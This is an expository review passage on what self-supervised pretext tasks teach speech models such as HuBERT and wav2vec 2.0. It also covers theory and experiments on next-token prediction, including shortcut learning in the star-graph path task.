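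With the crude labels, a network trained to label only visible slices was useless. It could succeed by imitating the clustering, without learning anything about speech beyond the labels. To label a hidden slice, a network has to infer the missing sound from the surrounding speech. Hsu and colleagues argued that consistent labels therefore matter more than correct ones. As the labels improved, it mattered less which slices the loss covered, and with labels from a system trained on transcripts, predicting only hidden slices did slightly worse than the alternatives.

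### Why the last layers of some models return to acoustics

*Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) examined where eleven models, including several versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, hold different kinds of information. It used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of a layer's activations that correlate best with another set of variables, such as indicators of which word the speaker is saying. The resulting score is at most 1.

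In wav2vec 2.0 and two models with the same type of loss, information about phones and words peaked in the middle layers and dropped in the last ones. The last layers became more similar to the output of the convolutional encoder, which describes only the local sound. Autoencoders show the same pattern, moving away from their input and then reconstructing it. In HuBERT and its relatives, phone and word information peaked in higher layers, and the last layers moved back toward the encoder's output less strongly.

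The likely reason is that wav2vec 2.0 has to identify targets made from the encoder's local output, so its last layers turn the middle layers' output back into a description of sound. HuBERT's final targets come from a middle layer of an earlier network, which already describes speech more abstractly. The two models also have different losses, so comparing the finished models could not show which difference mattered more. Pasad and colleagues suspected that it was the source of the targets, partly because Hsu and colleagues had found that phone information peaked lower in the first-round HuBERT, which learned from spectral clusters.

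Layers with more word information usually did better on speech recognition and on classifying a speaker's intent, and a single middle layer often matched a learned combination of all the layers. But in the large wav2vec 2.0, a recognizer failed to train on two of the highest layers, despite their respectable scores for phones.

### Changing the loss and keeping the targets

Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the two explanations. They trained HuBERT for two rounds in the usual way and trained another version with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss, using 100 distractors. Within each round, both versions had the same pseudo-labels, architecture, data and number of training updates. The second-round labels came from the sixth layer of the ordinary first-round HuBERT.

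The type of loss made little difference to the results, but the round made a large one:

| Measure | First round, either loss | Second round, either loss |
|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation with words | About 0.60, in layers 6 and 7 | About 0.66, in layer 9 |
| Words in the last layers | Fall to near the starting level | Fall much less |
| Phonemes after layer 9 | Fall sharply | No sharp fall |
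| Speakers in the last layers | Reach their highest level | Drop markedly |

Huo and Dunbar tested whether the total amount of training explained the difference, since second-round networks also depend on the training of a first-round network. They trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for as many updates as both rounds combined, and it still resembled the first-round networks. They also trained HuBERT for a third round, which raised the correlation with words again and lowered the correlation with speakers, while the correlation with phonemes stayed about the same.

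The number of clusters also rose from 100 to 500 between the first two rounds, but this is unlikely to explain the result. When Hsu and colleagues grouped the spectral summaries into 500 clusters instead of 100, the word error rate was slightly higher. The third round also brought further changes, although the number of clusters stayed at 500.

Huo and Dunbar limit their conclusion to small models of this family and to correlations with phonemes, words and speakers. The losses they compared were also fairly similar. Both reward the network for scoring the right pseudo-label higher than others, and they differ only in whether those others are all the remaining labels or a sample from the same recording. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about losses that differ more, such as pixel reconstruction and joint embedding in vision.

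Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing HuBERT's two training rounds after equal numbers of updates. Both rounds used the same loss, but the layer where a probe identified phonemes best moved from the fifth in the first round to the ninth in the second. At the end of the second round, which was longer, phoneme scores in the top three layers averaged 0.74, compared with 0.61 at the end of the first. Scores in the lowest three layers were almost the same. Absolute pitch remained easiest to read from the first layer throughout. The second round trains a new network from scratch, and the researchers had only two checkpoints from it, so they could not trace how the phoneme peak formed in a higher layer.

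Refined targets do not explain every difference between the last layers of these models. *InsideSSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) found that the small wav2vec 2.0's representations lost most of their diversity near the top and became sensitive to added noise and changes of pitch, while HuBERT's did not. But the top layers of data2vec, which predicts another network's upper-layer representations, also became sensitive to such changes. The paper left the cause open.

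### What happens to the speaker's voice

Clustering helps explain why refinement reduces speaker information. In *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, Van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021) sorted the vectors of a contrastive predictive network into 50 clusters. A linear probe identified the speaker with 93.4% accuracy from the original vectors but only 3.4% from the cluster numbers, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing among the 40 speakers. Phone accuracy also fell, from 75.7% to 46.6%, but remained far above chance. If HuBERT's clusters also lose most speaker information, its second-round targets hardly reward the top layers for keeping it. Huo and Dunbar add that the spectral summaries used in the first round already reduce speaker differences.

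Speaker and phone information are easy to separate in many models because they lie in different directions. Liu and colleagues averaged a network's vectors for each speaker and for each phone, then found the directions in which each set of averages varied most. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel), the 20 main speaker directions had an average alignment of only 0.13 with the closest phone direction. When they removed all the speaker directions from the larger network's vectors, the probe's error on speakers rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while its error on phones rose only from 25.18% to 25.37%.

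Some of the speaker information may have been outside those directions. Van Niekerk and colleagues tried to remove the voice in a simpler way, by giving every recording's vectors the same mean and spread. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying speakers dropped from 93.4% to 14.8%, but a probe with a hidden layer still reached 89.0%. Most of the speaker information therefore remained in a form that the linear probe could not detect.

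In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same near-right angles in all six trained models they tested, including HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Phones tended to be easier to identify from layers with clearer separation, although an untrained HuBERT also had a fair amount of separation in its last layers.

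Mohamed, Liu and colleagues' speaker results seem to contradict those of Huo and Dunbar. They identified speakers less accurately from wav2vec 2.0's late layers than from an untrained network, whereas Huo and Dunbar found that speaker correlations in similar networks were highest in the top layers. This may be because the 2024 study tested single vectors, while Huo and Dunbar averaged the vectors over a whole recording. Averaging cancels much of the variation between sounds and leaves what stays constant, such as the voice. Van Niekerk and colleagues identified 95.8% of speakers just by comparing such averages.

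### The order in which networks learn the structure of speech

Refined targets also change the order in which a network learns. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained two wav2vec 2.0 models, two first-round HuBERTs and two second-round HuBERTs on 831 hours of Dutch. They saved copies throughout training and tested each copy for nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to grammar.

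In wav2vec 2.0 and the first-round HuBERT, measures of acoustic structure peaked first during training, followed by those of phones, syllables and words, and then those of parts of speech and grammatical relations. After about 10,000 updates, one wav2vec 2.0 model scored higher on most measures of language than a comparison model trained on non-speech sounds, but it took about 25,000 and 50,000 updates to do so on the two grammatical measures. Grammar may come last because the network has to distinguish words before it can relate them, but de Heer Kloots and colleagues point out that only an intervention during training could establish this.

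The second-round HuBERT learned the different kinds of structure more in parallel, and its scores for phones and syllables peaked first. Its targets, taken from the first-round network's sixth layer, also represented phones and syllables best. Since both rounds of HuBERT use the same loss and wav2vec 2.0 uses a different one, these results again suggest that the targets determine which information a model keeps.

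The second-round network also learned grammatical information that its targets barely contained. The layer that supplied the labels represented parts of speech and grammatical relations no more clearly than the model trained on non-speech sounds did, but the second-round network represented both better than any layer of the first-round network did. Predicting hidden stretches of somewhat abstract labels seems to require knowledge of how words combine, even if no single label contains it.

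### How much the data, targets, negatives and loss matter

The data have to contain speech, since the model trained on other sounds scored lower on all nine kinds of structure. The choice of language matters less. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) tested wav2vec 2.0 models pretrained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. Each was somewhat better at the phones and tones of its own language, but this advantage was usually small and appeared only from about the fourth to sixth layer. All four models showed a similar pattern across layers and represented speakers and phones in nearly separate directions. The advantage was largest for Vietnamese, but that model had also trained on the most speech, so Gubian and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of language from the effect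 of the amount of training data.

Even small changes to the targets can affect what a network learns. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts a probability for each of 100 clusters instead of a single cluster number. They left the most likely cluster's target probability unchanged and shuffled the other probabilities among the remaining clusters. This removed only the information about which other clusters a sound resembled, but phone accuracy still fell in all three repetitions, by 0.12, 1.07 and 1.55 points. These losses are small, and the experiment used only 20 hours of speech.

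Of the four factors, the source of the targets has the best-supported effect on which layers of a speech model encode phones and words, and on how much speaker information remains in the last layers. The choice of negatives had a large effect in one case, where the network could reject all of them by the speaker's voice. Ordinary HuBERT avoids this shortcut because it predicts from a fixed list of labels and needs no negatives from other recordings.

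The loss also affects what a model keeps, but where it is applied matters more than whether it is contrastive. When the labels were crude, a network trained with the loss on visible slices was useless, and moving the loss to hidden slices made it useful. There is less evidence about losses that differ more from these. Liu and colleagues also tested a network that predicts the next spectral values directly, without negatives, and found that it too represented speakers and phones in nearly separate directions. But that network also differed from the contrastive ones in input, size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

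## What should we expect of next-token prediction?

Vision and speech researchers usually found out what a pretext task taught only after training a network on it. But a few theorems give conditions under which solving a prediction task must produce useful features. These theorems all assume that what the network predicts is related to what someone later wants to know.

### When prediction has to produce useful features

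Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, studied networks that predict one part of an input from another. Suppose a network predicts how blue the background of a photograph is from the rest of the picture, and the downstream task is to tell seas from deserts. Say blueness averages 0.8 for seas and 0.2 for deserts. Suppose also that once you know which of the two a picture shows, the rest of it gives no further hint about the blueness. Then the best prediction for a picture x is

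predicted blueness = 0.8 × P(sea | x) + 0.2 × P(desert | x) = 0.2 + 0.6 × P(sea | x)

A network that predicts 0.65 has in effect computed a 0.75 probability that the picture shows a sea. A linear layer can recover that probability, however complicated the relation between pixels and label is.

The proof assumes that the input and the target are independent given the label, that the average target differs enough between labels, and that the network has solved the pretext task perfectly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that exact independence is rare in practice, so they also proved an approximate version in which other hidden variables, such as a building's architectural style, can explain part of the connection between input and target. The error of a linear probe then has three parts. The first comes from having few labelled examples, the second from any dependence between input and target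 that the label and hidden variables leave unexplained, and the third from how far the network is from solving the pretext task. Adding labelled examples shrinks only the first.

In a simple model of text, an author chooses a mixture of topics and draws every word independently from that mixture. A network learns to predict the words in the second half of a document from the first half. The halves depend on each other only through the topics, so the number of labelled documents that a probe needs grows only with the number of topics.

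Lee and colleagues used squared error, but the exact argument carries over to an ideal next-token predictor. This is because if we write the next token as a list with a 1 for the token that occurs and a 0 for every other, the average of this list in a given context is the list of next-token probabilities. The difficulty is the independence assumption. Even when we know that a review is positive, its next word still depends on the preceding words because of grammar.

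Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, did without independence. They pointed out that people can rephrase many classification tasks as sentence completion. To classify a film review, for example, one can add "This movie is" to the end and compare the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word. They call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it well. For such tasks they proved that

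task loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here τ is the loss of the best weighted sum of the true probabilities, and B is the largest weight that this sum may give to any word. The model's next-word loss is ε above the lowest possible value, and γ is roughly the share of the training contexts that look like the task's inputs.

This bound is very loose. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and reviews making up 1% of the training text, the square root is 1.41, while a classifier that always outputs 0 has a hinge loss of only 1. The bound is so high because it allows for the worst case, in which all the model's errors fall on film reviews.

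The experiments are more encouraging. Saunshi and colleagues gave linear classifiers different outputs of a small GPT-2 model:

| What the classifier received | Film reviews, 2 classes (%) | The same with a prompt added (%) | News topics, 4 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 768 numbers in the representation | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant tokens | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 |
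| Probabilities of one or two tokens per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 |
| 768 random mixtures of all the probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 |

Classifiers did fairly well using only a handful of well-chosen probabilities, so these tasks are close to sentence completion. Classifiers using the full representation did better, but the theorem doesn't explain why, because it covers only classifiers that use the model's probabilities. Extending it to the representation requires a linear relation that holds only weakly in GPT-2, where the best linear fit left 18 to 39% unexplained.

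Wang's theorem concerns the vector that the prediction head stores for each token. It measures how different two tokens' typical contexts are by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An increasing function of the distance between the two vectors matches this quantity, up to an error of

√(ε / frequency of the rarer token)

where ε is again the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. The theorem assumes that ε is small, that the head computes probabilities in the usual way, and that the context vectors vary enough in every relevant direction to tell the token vectors apart. If ε is 0.0001, the error is 0.1 for tokens that each make up 1% of the text. For a token that occurs once in 10,000, the error is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

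Models can do better than this guarantee. Wang trained small models on an artificial language with 48 tokens, and the better ones came within about 0.074 of the lowest possible loss. For a token of average frequency, the guarantee's error term would then be about 1.9, which is too large to be informative because the scale ends at 1. Distances between groups of token vectors still had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts. The theorems' conditions are therefore sufficient for useful features but not necessary.

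They also describe networks that have already solved their task, so they leave out how prediction can help a network learn one. Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, trained transformers to classify small photographs presented as a sequence of pixels. Networks trained only on labels reached about 50% accuracy, while those that first learned to fill in hidden pixels of the same photographs reached 72%. Much of the gain came from attention, the mechanism that controls which other positions a transformer draws information from. On these photographs, networks trained only on labels did no worse when the researchers froze their attention weights at random values, so prediction seems to have taught the attention layers something that labels did not.

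### Five expectations

The theorems do not determine which of several sufficient cues a network will learn, or what happens to information that does not help with the prediction. The vision and speech experiments are a better guide to both questions, and they suggest five expectations about language models.

1. Networks learn easy cues first, and these cues can starve harder ones of training signal. An arrow stamped on every photograph had this effect on rotation networks, and so did random numbers attached to pictures in contrastive learning. The next-token loss allows it too. If a cue already gives the correct token a probability p, each update raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. At p = 0.99 the push is a fiftieth of what it is at p = 0.5, which leaves little incentive to learn another route to the same answer. The expectation is wrong if language models learn a harder pattern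 equally fast and equally well whether or not an easy cue predicts the same tokens.

2. Networks keep information only weakly, or lose it, if their targets do not reward it. The top layers of second-round HuBERT, for instance, held less information about the speaker than those of first-round HuBERT, whose targets were cruder. A successful probe would not be enough to refute this for language models, because a transformer's skip connections can carry parts of the input upwards unchanged. Stronger counter-evidence would be information that helps predict no token in the training text, yet is easier to read from the trained model than from an untrained one, right up to the last layers.

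3. The last layers specialise in the training task, and the middle layers hold more general features. This was the pattern in rotation networks, in image models that predict the next patch, and in wav2vec 2.0. The last layer of a language model has to deliver its results in a form that the head can convert into token probabilities. By the argument of Saunshi and colleagues, it should therefore do well on tasks that amount to completing a sentence. If it also matched the best middle layer on a wide range of other tasks, the expectation would fail.

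4. An equal or lower loss does not guarantee better features. Jigsaw networks solved more puzzles when the tiles had no gaps between them, and learned worse features. Among similar networks trained on the same version of a task, however, better scores often did go with better features, so a correlation within one family of language models would not count against this expectation. It would take a relation between loss and downstream performance that stayed the same across architectures, model sizes and training methods.

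5. Changing the targets or the inputs removes shortcuts that more data leaves in place. SimCLR's colour distortion did this for colour histograms, and Van Assel and colleagues proved for linear models that extra unlabelled data cannot make up for unsuitable alterations. More text should help against a cue that sometimes fails, because a larger corpus contains more of the failures. It should not help against a cue that is right throughout the corpus. Two results would refute the expectation: a model that stops relying on such a cue simply because it has seen more text of the same kind, or one that goes on relying on it after a change of targets or inputs has made it useless during training.

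### What the next-token loss determines

The analogy behind these expectations is weakest where next-token prediction differs from the older pretext tasks, and one difference is the loss. The next-token loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

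Suppose the next word is "sat" with probability 0.7 and "slept" with probability 0.3. A model that assigns these probabilities has an expected log loss of 0.61. Assigning 0.9 to "sat" raises the loss to 0.76, and assigning 0.5 raises it to 0.69. If training instead rewarded the model with the probability it assigned to the word that occurred, assigning 0.7 to "sat" would score 0.58 on average and assigning 1 would score 0.70, so the model would learn to exaggerate. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Log loss is one such rule, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses training language models with others.

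A network trained to predict image patches with squared error on pixels can reach the lowest loss by predicting the average of the plausible patches, without representing each one separately. To reach its lowest loss, a next-token model has to give each possible next token the correct probability.

A contrastive encoder can in theory reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring shape altogether. A language model at its lowest possible loss can ignore a feature only if, in contexts from the corpus, other features always supply the same information about the next token. This limit doesn't apply to models that fall short of the lowest loss, which probably include all models trained on real text.

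### What it leaves open inside the model

The loss determines a model's features much less tightly than it determines the probabilities. As Wang points out, multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix and adjusting the token vectors to compensate leaves the predictions exactly the same. This does little harm to a linear probe, which can undo the multiplication. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a proof that two models' representations can differ only in this way if the models make identical predictions in every context and their vectors span the whole representation space. *All or None* (2024) extends the analysis to models whose vectors do not span the space, and finds that identical predictions then guarantee a weaker relationship between their representations.

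No two separately trained models make identical predictions, however, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical predictions guarantee very little about how similar the models' representations are. For example, one model's token vectors might point outwards from the centre of a circle, with each context vector close to the vector of its most likely token. A second model might use the same vectors but assign them to tokens in a different order, with its context vectors moved to match. As the token vectors get longer, both models give the same token a probability close to 1 in each context, so the difference between their predictions approaches zero. But tokens that are neighbours in one model may be far apart in the other, and no linear map converts one arrangement into the other.

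This doesn't contradict Wang's theorem. When every context allows only one next token, no two tokens share a context, so all tokens are equally dissimilar and any well-spread arrangement works equally well. Many contexts in real text allow several continuations, which constrains the arrangement more. Nielsen and colleagues did find very different representations in some image classifiers that performed equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

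These results concern the last layer, whose output goes directly to the head. Middle-layer representations are harder to determine. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues proved in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) that two models with the same outputs also have nearly the same middle-layer representations, apart from rotations, reflections and shifts. This holds only if the later layers hardly stretch or compress distances, which they say is difficult to test.

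In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) investigated how much this freedom matters for downstream tasks. They used artificial text generated by a random grammar, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. They trained transformers to predict hidden words, then used linear probes to identify grammatical categories at different places in the sentence structure. They also trained a transformer with an extra objective designed to spoil its features without raising its loss. Their third model was a hypothetical lookup table whose representation is the list of correct probabilities.

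| Model | Pretraining loss | Probe accuracy, task A (%) | Probe accuracy, task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Transformer with deliberately spoiled features | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table had the lowest possible loss and the worst features. This strongly supports the expectation that a lower loss does not guarantee better features, at least on artificial text and for masked prediction. It also shows that sentence completion cannot fully explain useful features, since a probe did better on the ordinary transformer's representation than on the true probabilities.

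Ordinary training found good features anyway. Accuracy kept rising after the loss stopped falling, and larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues attributed this to the randomness of training on small batches, which keeps nudging the weights after the loss levels off. They proved that, under some conditions, this moves the weights towards flat regions, where small changes to them hardly affect the loss. Models in flatter regions also had better features in their experiments. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* likewise shows that gradient descent tends towards particular solutions among the many that minimise the next-token loss. What a language model learns therefore depends on its training procedure and size as well as its objective.

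### How text differs from pictures and sound

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they chose which details to mention. A sentence about a dog on a lawn leaves out the individual blades of grass, which a model predicting pixels has to account for. Van Assel and colleagues found that reconstruction suits data with little irrelevant variation, and text has less of it than photographs do. But text still contains many names, dates and page numbers that no reader could guess and few downstream tasks need.

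Text also comes with a vocabulary, whereas *HuBERT* had to create one by clustering sounds. A finite vocabulary makes it easy to calculate the exact probability of the next item. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) had to use a different scoring rule for training because likelihoods are intractable for continuous data. Developers still choose how to split text into tokens, but the tokens are pieces of words that people already use to convey meaning.

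Pictures are easier to learn from than text in one respect. Two photographs that differ slightly in every pixel look almost the same, so a network can treat them alike from the start. Wang points out that sequences of tokens have no built-in measure of similarity like this. Replacing "now" with "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewording it completely may leave the meaning unchanged. A language model has to learn which contexts are similar. So although vision research gives us reason to expect that language models will prefer easy cues, it can't show which cues are easy in text, and these are unlikely to resemble colour fringes or watermarks.

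Next-token prediction is also much harder to solve with easy cues alone. A single cue can be enough to solve a contrastive task, but a language model must make a new prediction at every token, and knowing a stock phrase helps only with the few tokens in that phrase. Easy cues should therefore prevent a model from learning harder ones mainly in the passages where the easy cues work. The model can still learn the harder pattern from other passages, unless the easy cue always appears with it.

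Researchers disagree about how close language models have come to the lowest possible loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reaching it on real text was computationally challenging, so they used artificial text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers should study large language models as if they had reached that loss, and ask which other properties distinguish models with the same loss. The remaining gap is hard to measure because nobody knows how unpredictable human writing is, but language models have kept improving as developers enlarged them and gave them more text.

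Finally, developers do not choose alterations in standard language-model pretraining. SimCLR's colour distortion discouraged its network from encoding colour, but nothing comparable discourages a language model from encoding style, spelling or the author's opinions. This removes one cause of lost information, because a language model can benefit from any detail that helps predict later text. But it also means developers cannot block a shortcut by adjusting an existing alteration. They would have to change the text, the targets or the order of prediction, and we cannot infer from the success of colour distortion in vision which of these would work.

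Next-token prediction doesn't alter its inputs, which also makes its theory easier to apply. Nelson and colleagues note that an important theorem about contrastive features assumes that the alterations vary the underlying properties of an image evenly in all directions. Researchers could check this only if they already knew those properties. The corresponding result for next-token prediction needs no assumption about alterations, but it requires the models being compared to make identical predictions.

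### From features to behaviour

Research on pretext tasks measured the features that networks learned and almost never their behaviour. Its standard results are probe accuracies, detection scores and word error rates, which show what someone can extract from a network or build on top of it. The research is therefore only indirect evidence about how language models are disposed to behave.

The loss is also a poor guide to behaviour on unusual prompts. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as "aaabbb". When given prompts that break this order, such as "abaa", it still made the numbers of a's and b's equal in 43.7% of cases. The researchers also trained two other models, one to follow the equal-numbers rule on such prompts and the other to break it. These two behaved very differently, but both reached the same minimal loss as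 the first model, because such prompts never occur in the training text.

Much the same applies to prompts that are merely rare. If a type of prompt makes up a billionth of the training text, a model's loss on it could be 20 units higher than the best possible model's, and its average loss would rise by only 0.00000002. Reizinger and colleagues proved, in a simplified model of text, that average loss can be just as insensitive to a lack of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They started from a distribution that has this ability and constructed another that is arbitrarily close in average loss but lacks the ability on sufficiently long prompts.

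Trained language models do learn in context, and the small transformer followed the rule far more often than an untrained one, which never did. So training favours some of the behaviours that the loss permits over others. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to the architecture and the training procedure. But we cannot tell from their proofs or the pretext experiments which behaviours training will favour when a user asks something that hardly anyone has written before.

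## Does next-token prediction learn shortcuts?

The easiest cues in text are repetition and common word sequences. A model can often predict the next word by copying what followed the same word earlier in the document, or by putting "Francisco" after "San". These cues are part of what a language model has to predict, because text is repetitive, whereas a watermark has nothing to do with the objects in a photograph. The first expectation was that models learn such cues before harder patterns, and that the cues can then reduce the training signal for those patterns.

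### What language models learn first

Attention heads help transformers copy text. Each head in an attention layer selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. Some, called induction heads, complete repeated pairs of tokens. If "Daphne Barrington" appeared earlier in a document and the current word is "Daphne", an induction head attends to the word that followed "Daphne" last time and makes "Barrington" more probable as the next word.

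Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for these heads by giving models a sequence of random tokens, usually 50, twice in a row. Knowledge of language doesn't help with random tokens, so a head that attends to the right place in the first copy is set up for copying. The heads appeared abruptly during training, at a point that depended on two settings:

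tokens seen ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages in each training update, and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the heads should appear after about 46 million tokens, and with 512 such passages, after about 407 million. The formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Other researchers have found the heads forming as late as 3 billion tokens, which is only 0.3% of a one-trillion-token training run.

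Induction heads form only if the training text contains enough repetition. When Aoyama and colleagues selected text so that only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, no induction heads formed. As the share rose, the heads became stronger. Models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer didn't develop them either, probably because passages that short seldom repeat anything.

Models also learn simple counts before more informative ones. Aoyama and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on sequences of a few symbols, in which the statistics kept changing, so the models had to infer them from the sequence itself. After the sequence A B A B A C A, for example, models early in training would give each symbol a probability of one third. Later they would match how often each symbol had occurred, giving A four sevenths, although A had never followed A. They would then learn to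 match how often each symbol had followed the current one, A, giving B two thirds and C one third.

Language models trained on ordinary text learn in a similar order. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models memorize the statistics of short word sequences well before their representations become more organized. None of this shows that the easy cues do harm, since a model that learns to copy early has nearly all of its training left to learn other things.

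### Five arms and one decision

In 2024 Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed a task to show how an easy cue could stop a model from learning a harder pattern. The prompt describes a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length run outwards from a start node. The model has to write out the path from the start to a goal at the end of one arm. Here is a star with five arms:

- 50 → 12 → 83 → 4 → 61
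- 50 → 37 → 9 → 72 → 28
- 50 → 95 → 16 → 40 → 3
- 50 → 21 → 66 → 58 → 87
- 50 → 74 → 33 → 19 → 45

The prompt gives only the 20 edges, such as 9 → 72 and 50 → 21, in random order, followed by the start and the goal. If the goal is 28, the answer is 50, 37, 9, 72, 28. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only one edge leads into each node. The edge into 28 comes from 72, the one into 72 from 9, and the one into 9 from 37.

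But the model has to write the path forwards, and teacher forcing gives it the true path so far at every step:

| True path so far | Next node | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | Trace the arm back from 28 |
| 50, 37 | 9 | Look up the edge that starts at 37 |
| 50, 37, 9 | 72 | Look up the edge that starts at 9 |
| 50, 37, 9, 72 | 28 | Look up the edge that starts at 72 |

An induction head can look up an edge by finding the earlier occurrence of a token and copying the token after it. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. A network that gives all 21 nodes equal probability has an average loss of 3.04 on these four predictions. If it learns to look up edges and gives the correct first node a probability of one in five, its average loss falls to 0.40,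 all of which comes from the first node.

The rest of the loss is hard to reduce gradually. To find the first node, the network has to take three correct steps back from the goal, and getting only one or two of them right does not improve its guess. If it had ten operations to choose from at each step, only one of 1,000 combinations would work. For a path of 20 nodes, there would be 10^18 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under assumptions of this kind, the time needed to learn the first node grows exponentially with the length of the path.

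They trained networks on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. One network was a small transformer, another was GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text, and the third was Mamba, a recurrent network without attention. The table shows how often each produced the correct path:

| Arms | Nodes on the path | Guessing (%) | Small transformer (%) | GPT-2 Large (%) | Mamba (%) |
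|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

Except on the stars with 20 arms, which the networks struggled to learn even on the training data, they chose an arm at random and followed it. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks followed that node's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

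When GPT-2 Large trained on the first node alone, it got 18.9% right with five arms, about the same as before, so the first node was just as hard to learn without the cheat. The cheat let the network get the other three predictions right without learning to trace an arm, which they might otherwise have taught it. When trained to write the path backwards from the goal, all three networks got at least 99.1% right with five arms, so they were capable of every step involved.

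In the star task, the model makes its mistake at the first decision. If it receives the correct first node, it nearly always completes the path, even when the path has 40 nodes. This failure differs from the better-known problem of errors accumulating as a model generates text, in which a model that gets each token right 99% of the time has only a 67% chance of producing 40 correct tokens in a row. The star-task failure arises in training, so catching errors during generation does not correct it.

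### Is the easy cue to blame?

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same failure on stars with two arms. Accuracy stayed at 50% however many graphs were used for training. The paper then replaced the stars with trees that branch at every node along the path, so that the previous node no longer determines the next one. Ordinary next-token training then worked, and improved with more data and larger models.

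This suggests that removing the easy cue lets the network learn the harder pattern. But the tree also adds several decisions to each path, some only a step or two from the goal. These may help the network learn to trace short distances before it has to trace long ones.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) argues that the original task lacks these easier steps. Frydenlund left the cheat available but sometimes named a different node on the correct arm as the target during training. In the example above, if the prompt names 9 instead of 28, the network needs only one step back to reach 37. Once it can do that, it can learn to take two steps, then three. Varying the target in this way made small stars learnable with ordinary teacher forcing, and so did training on arms of different lengths.

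The original set-up was difficult for other reasons too. When Frydenlund varied the targets but kept the other original settings, including a fixed collection of training graphs, only 3 of 20 training runs succeeded. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also describes the fixed collection as harder than generating fresh graphs for every batch, and attributes some of the disagreement between published results to this. However, even with fresh graphs, Frydenlund's networks trained on the plain task still performed at chance on stars with only nine nodes.

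Part of the difficulty comes from the architecture. In the transformers that Frydenlund used, as in standard language models, information flows only forwards through the text, so the network needs different procedures depending on which of two linked edges comes first. Some stars became learnable when Frydenlund changed only the order of the edges, listing those of each arm in sequence but still mixed in with those of the other arms.

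In another experiment, networks had to write out the first and last node of every arm before answering. They learned which nodes were first and which were last but could rarely pair them, and they solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Pairing the nodes doesn't require choosing between arms. Frydenlund concluded that the difficulty is in tracing an arm rather than in planning.

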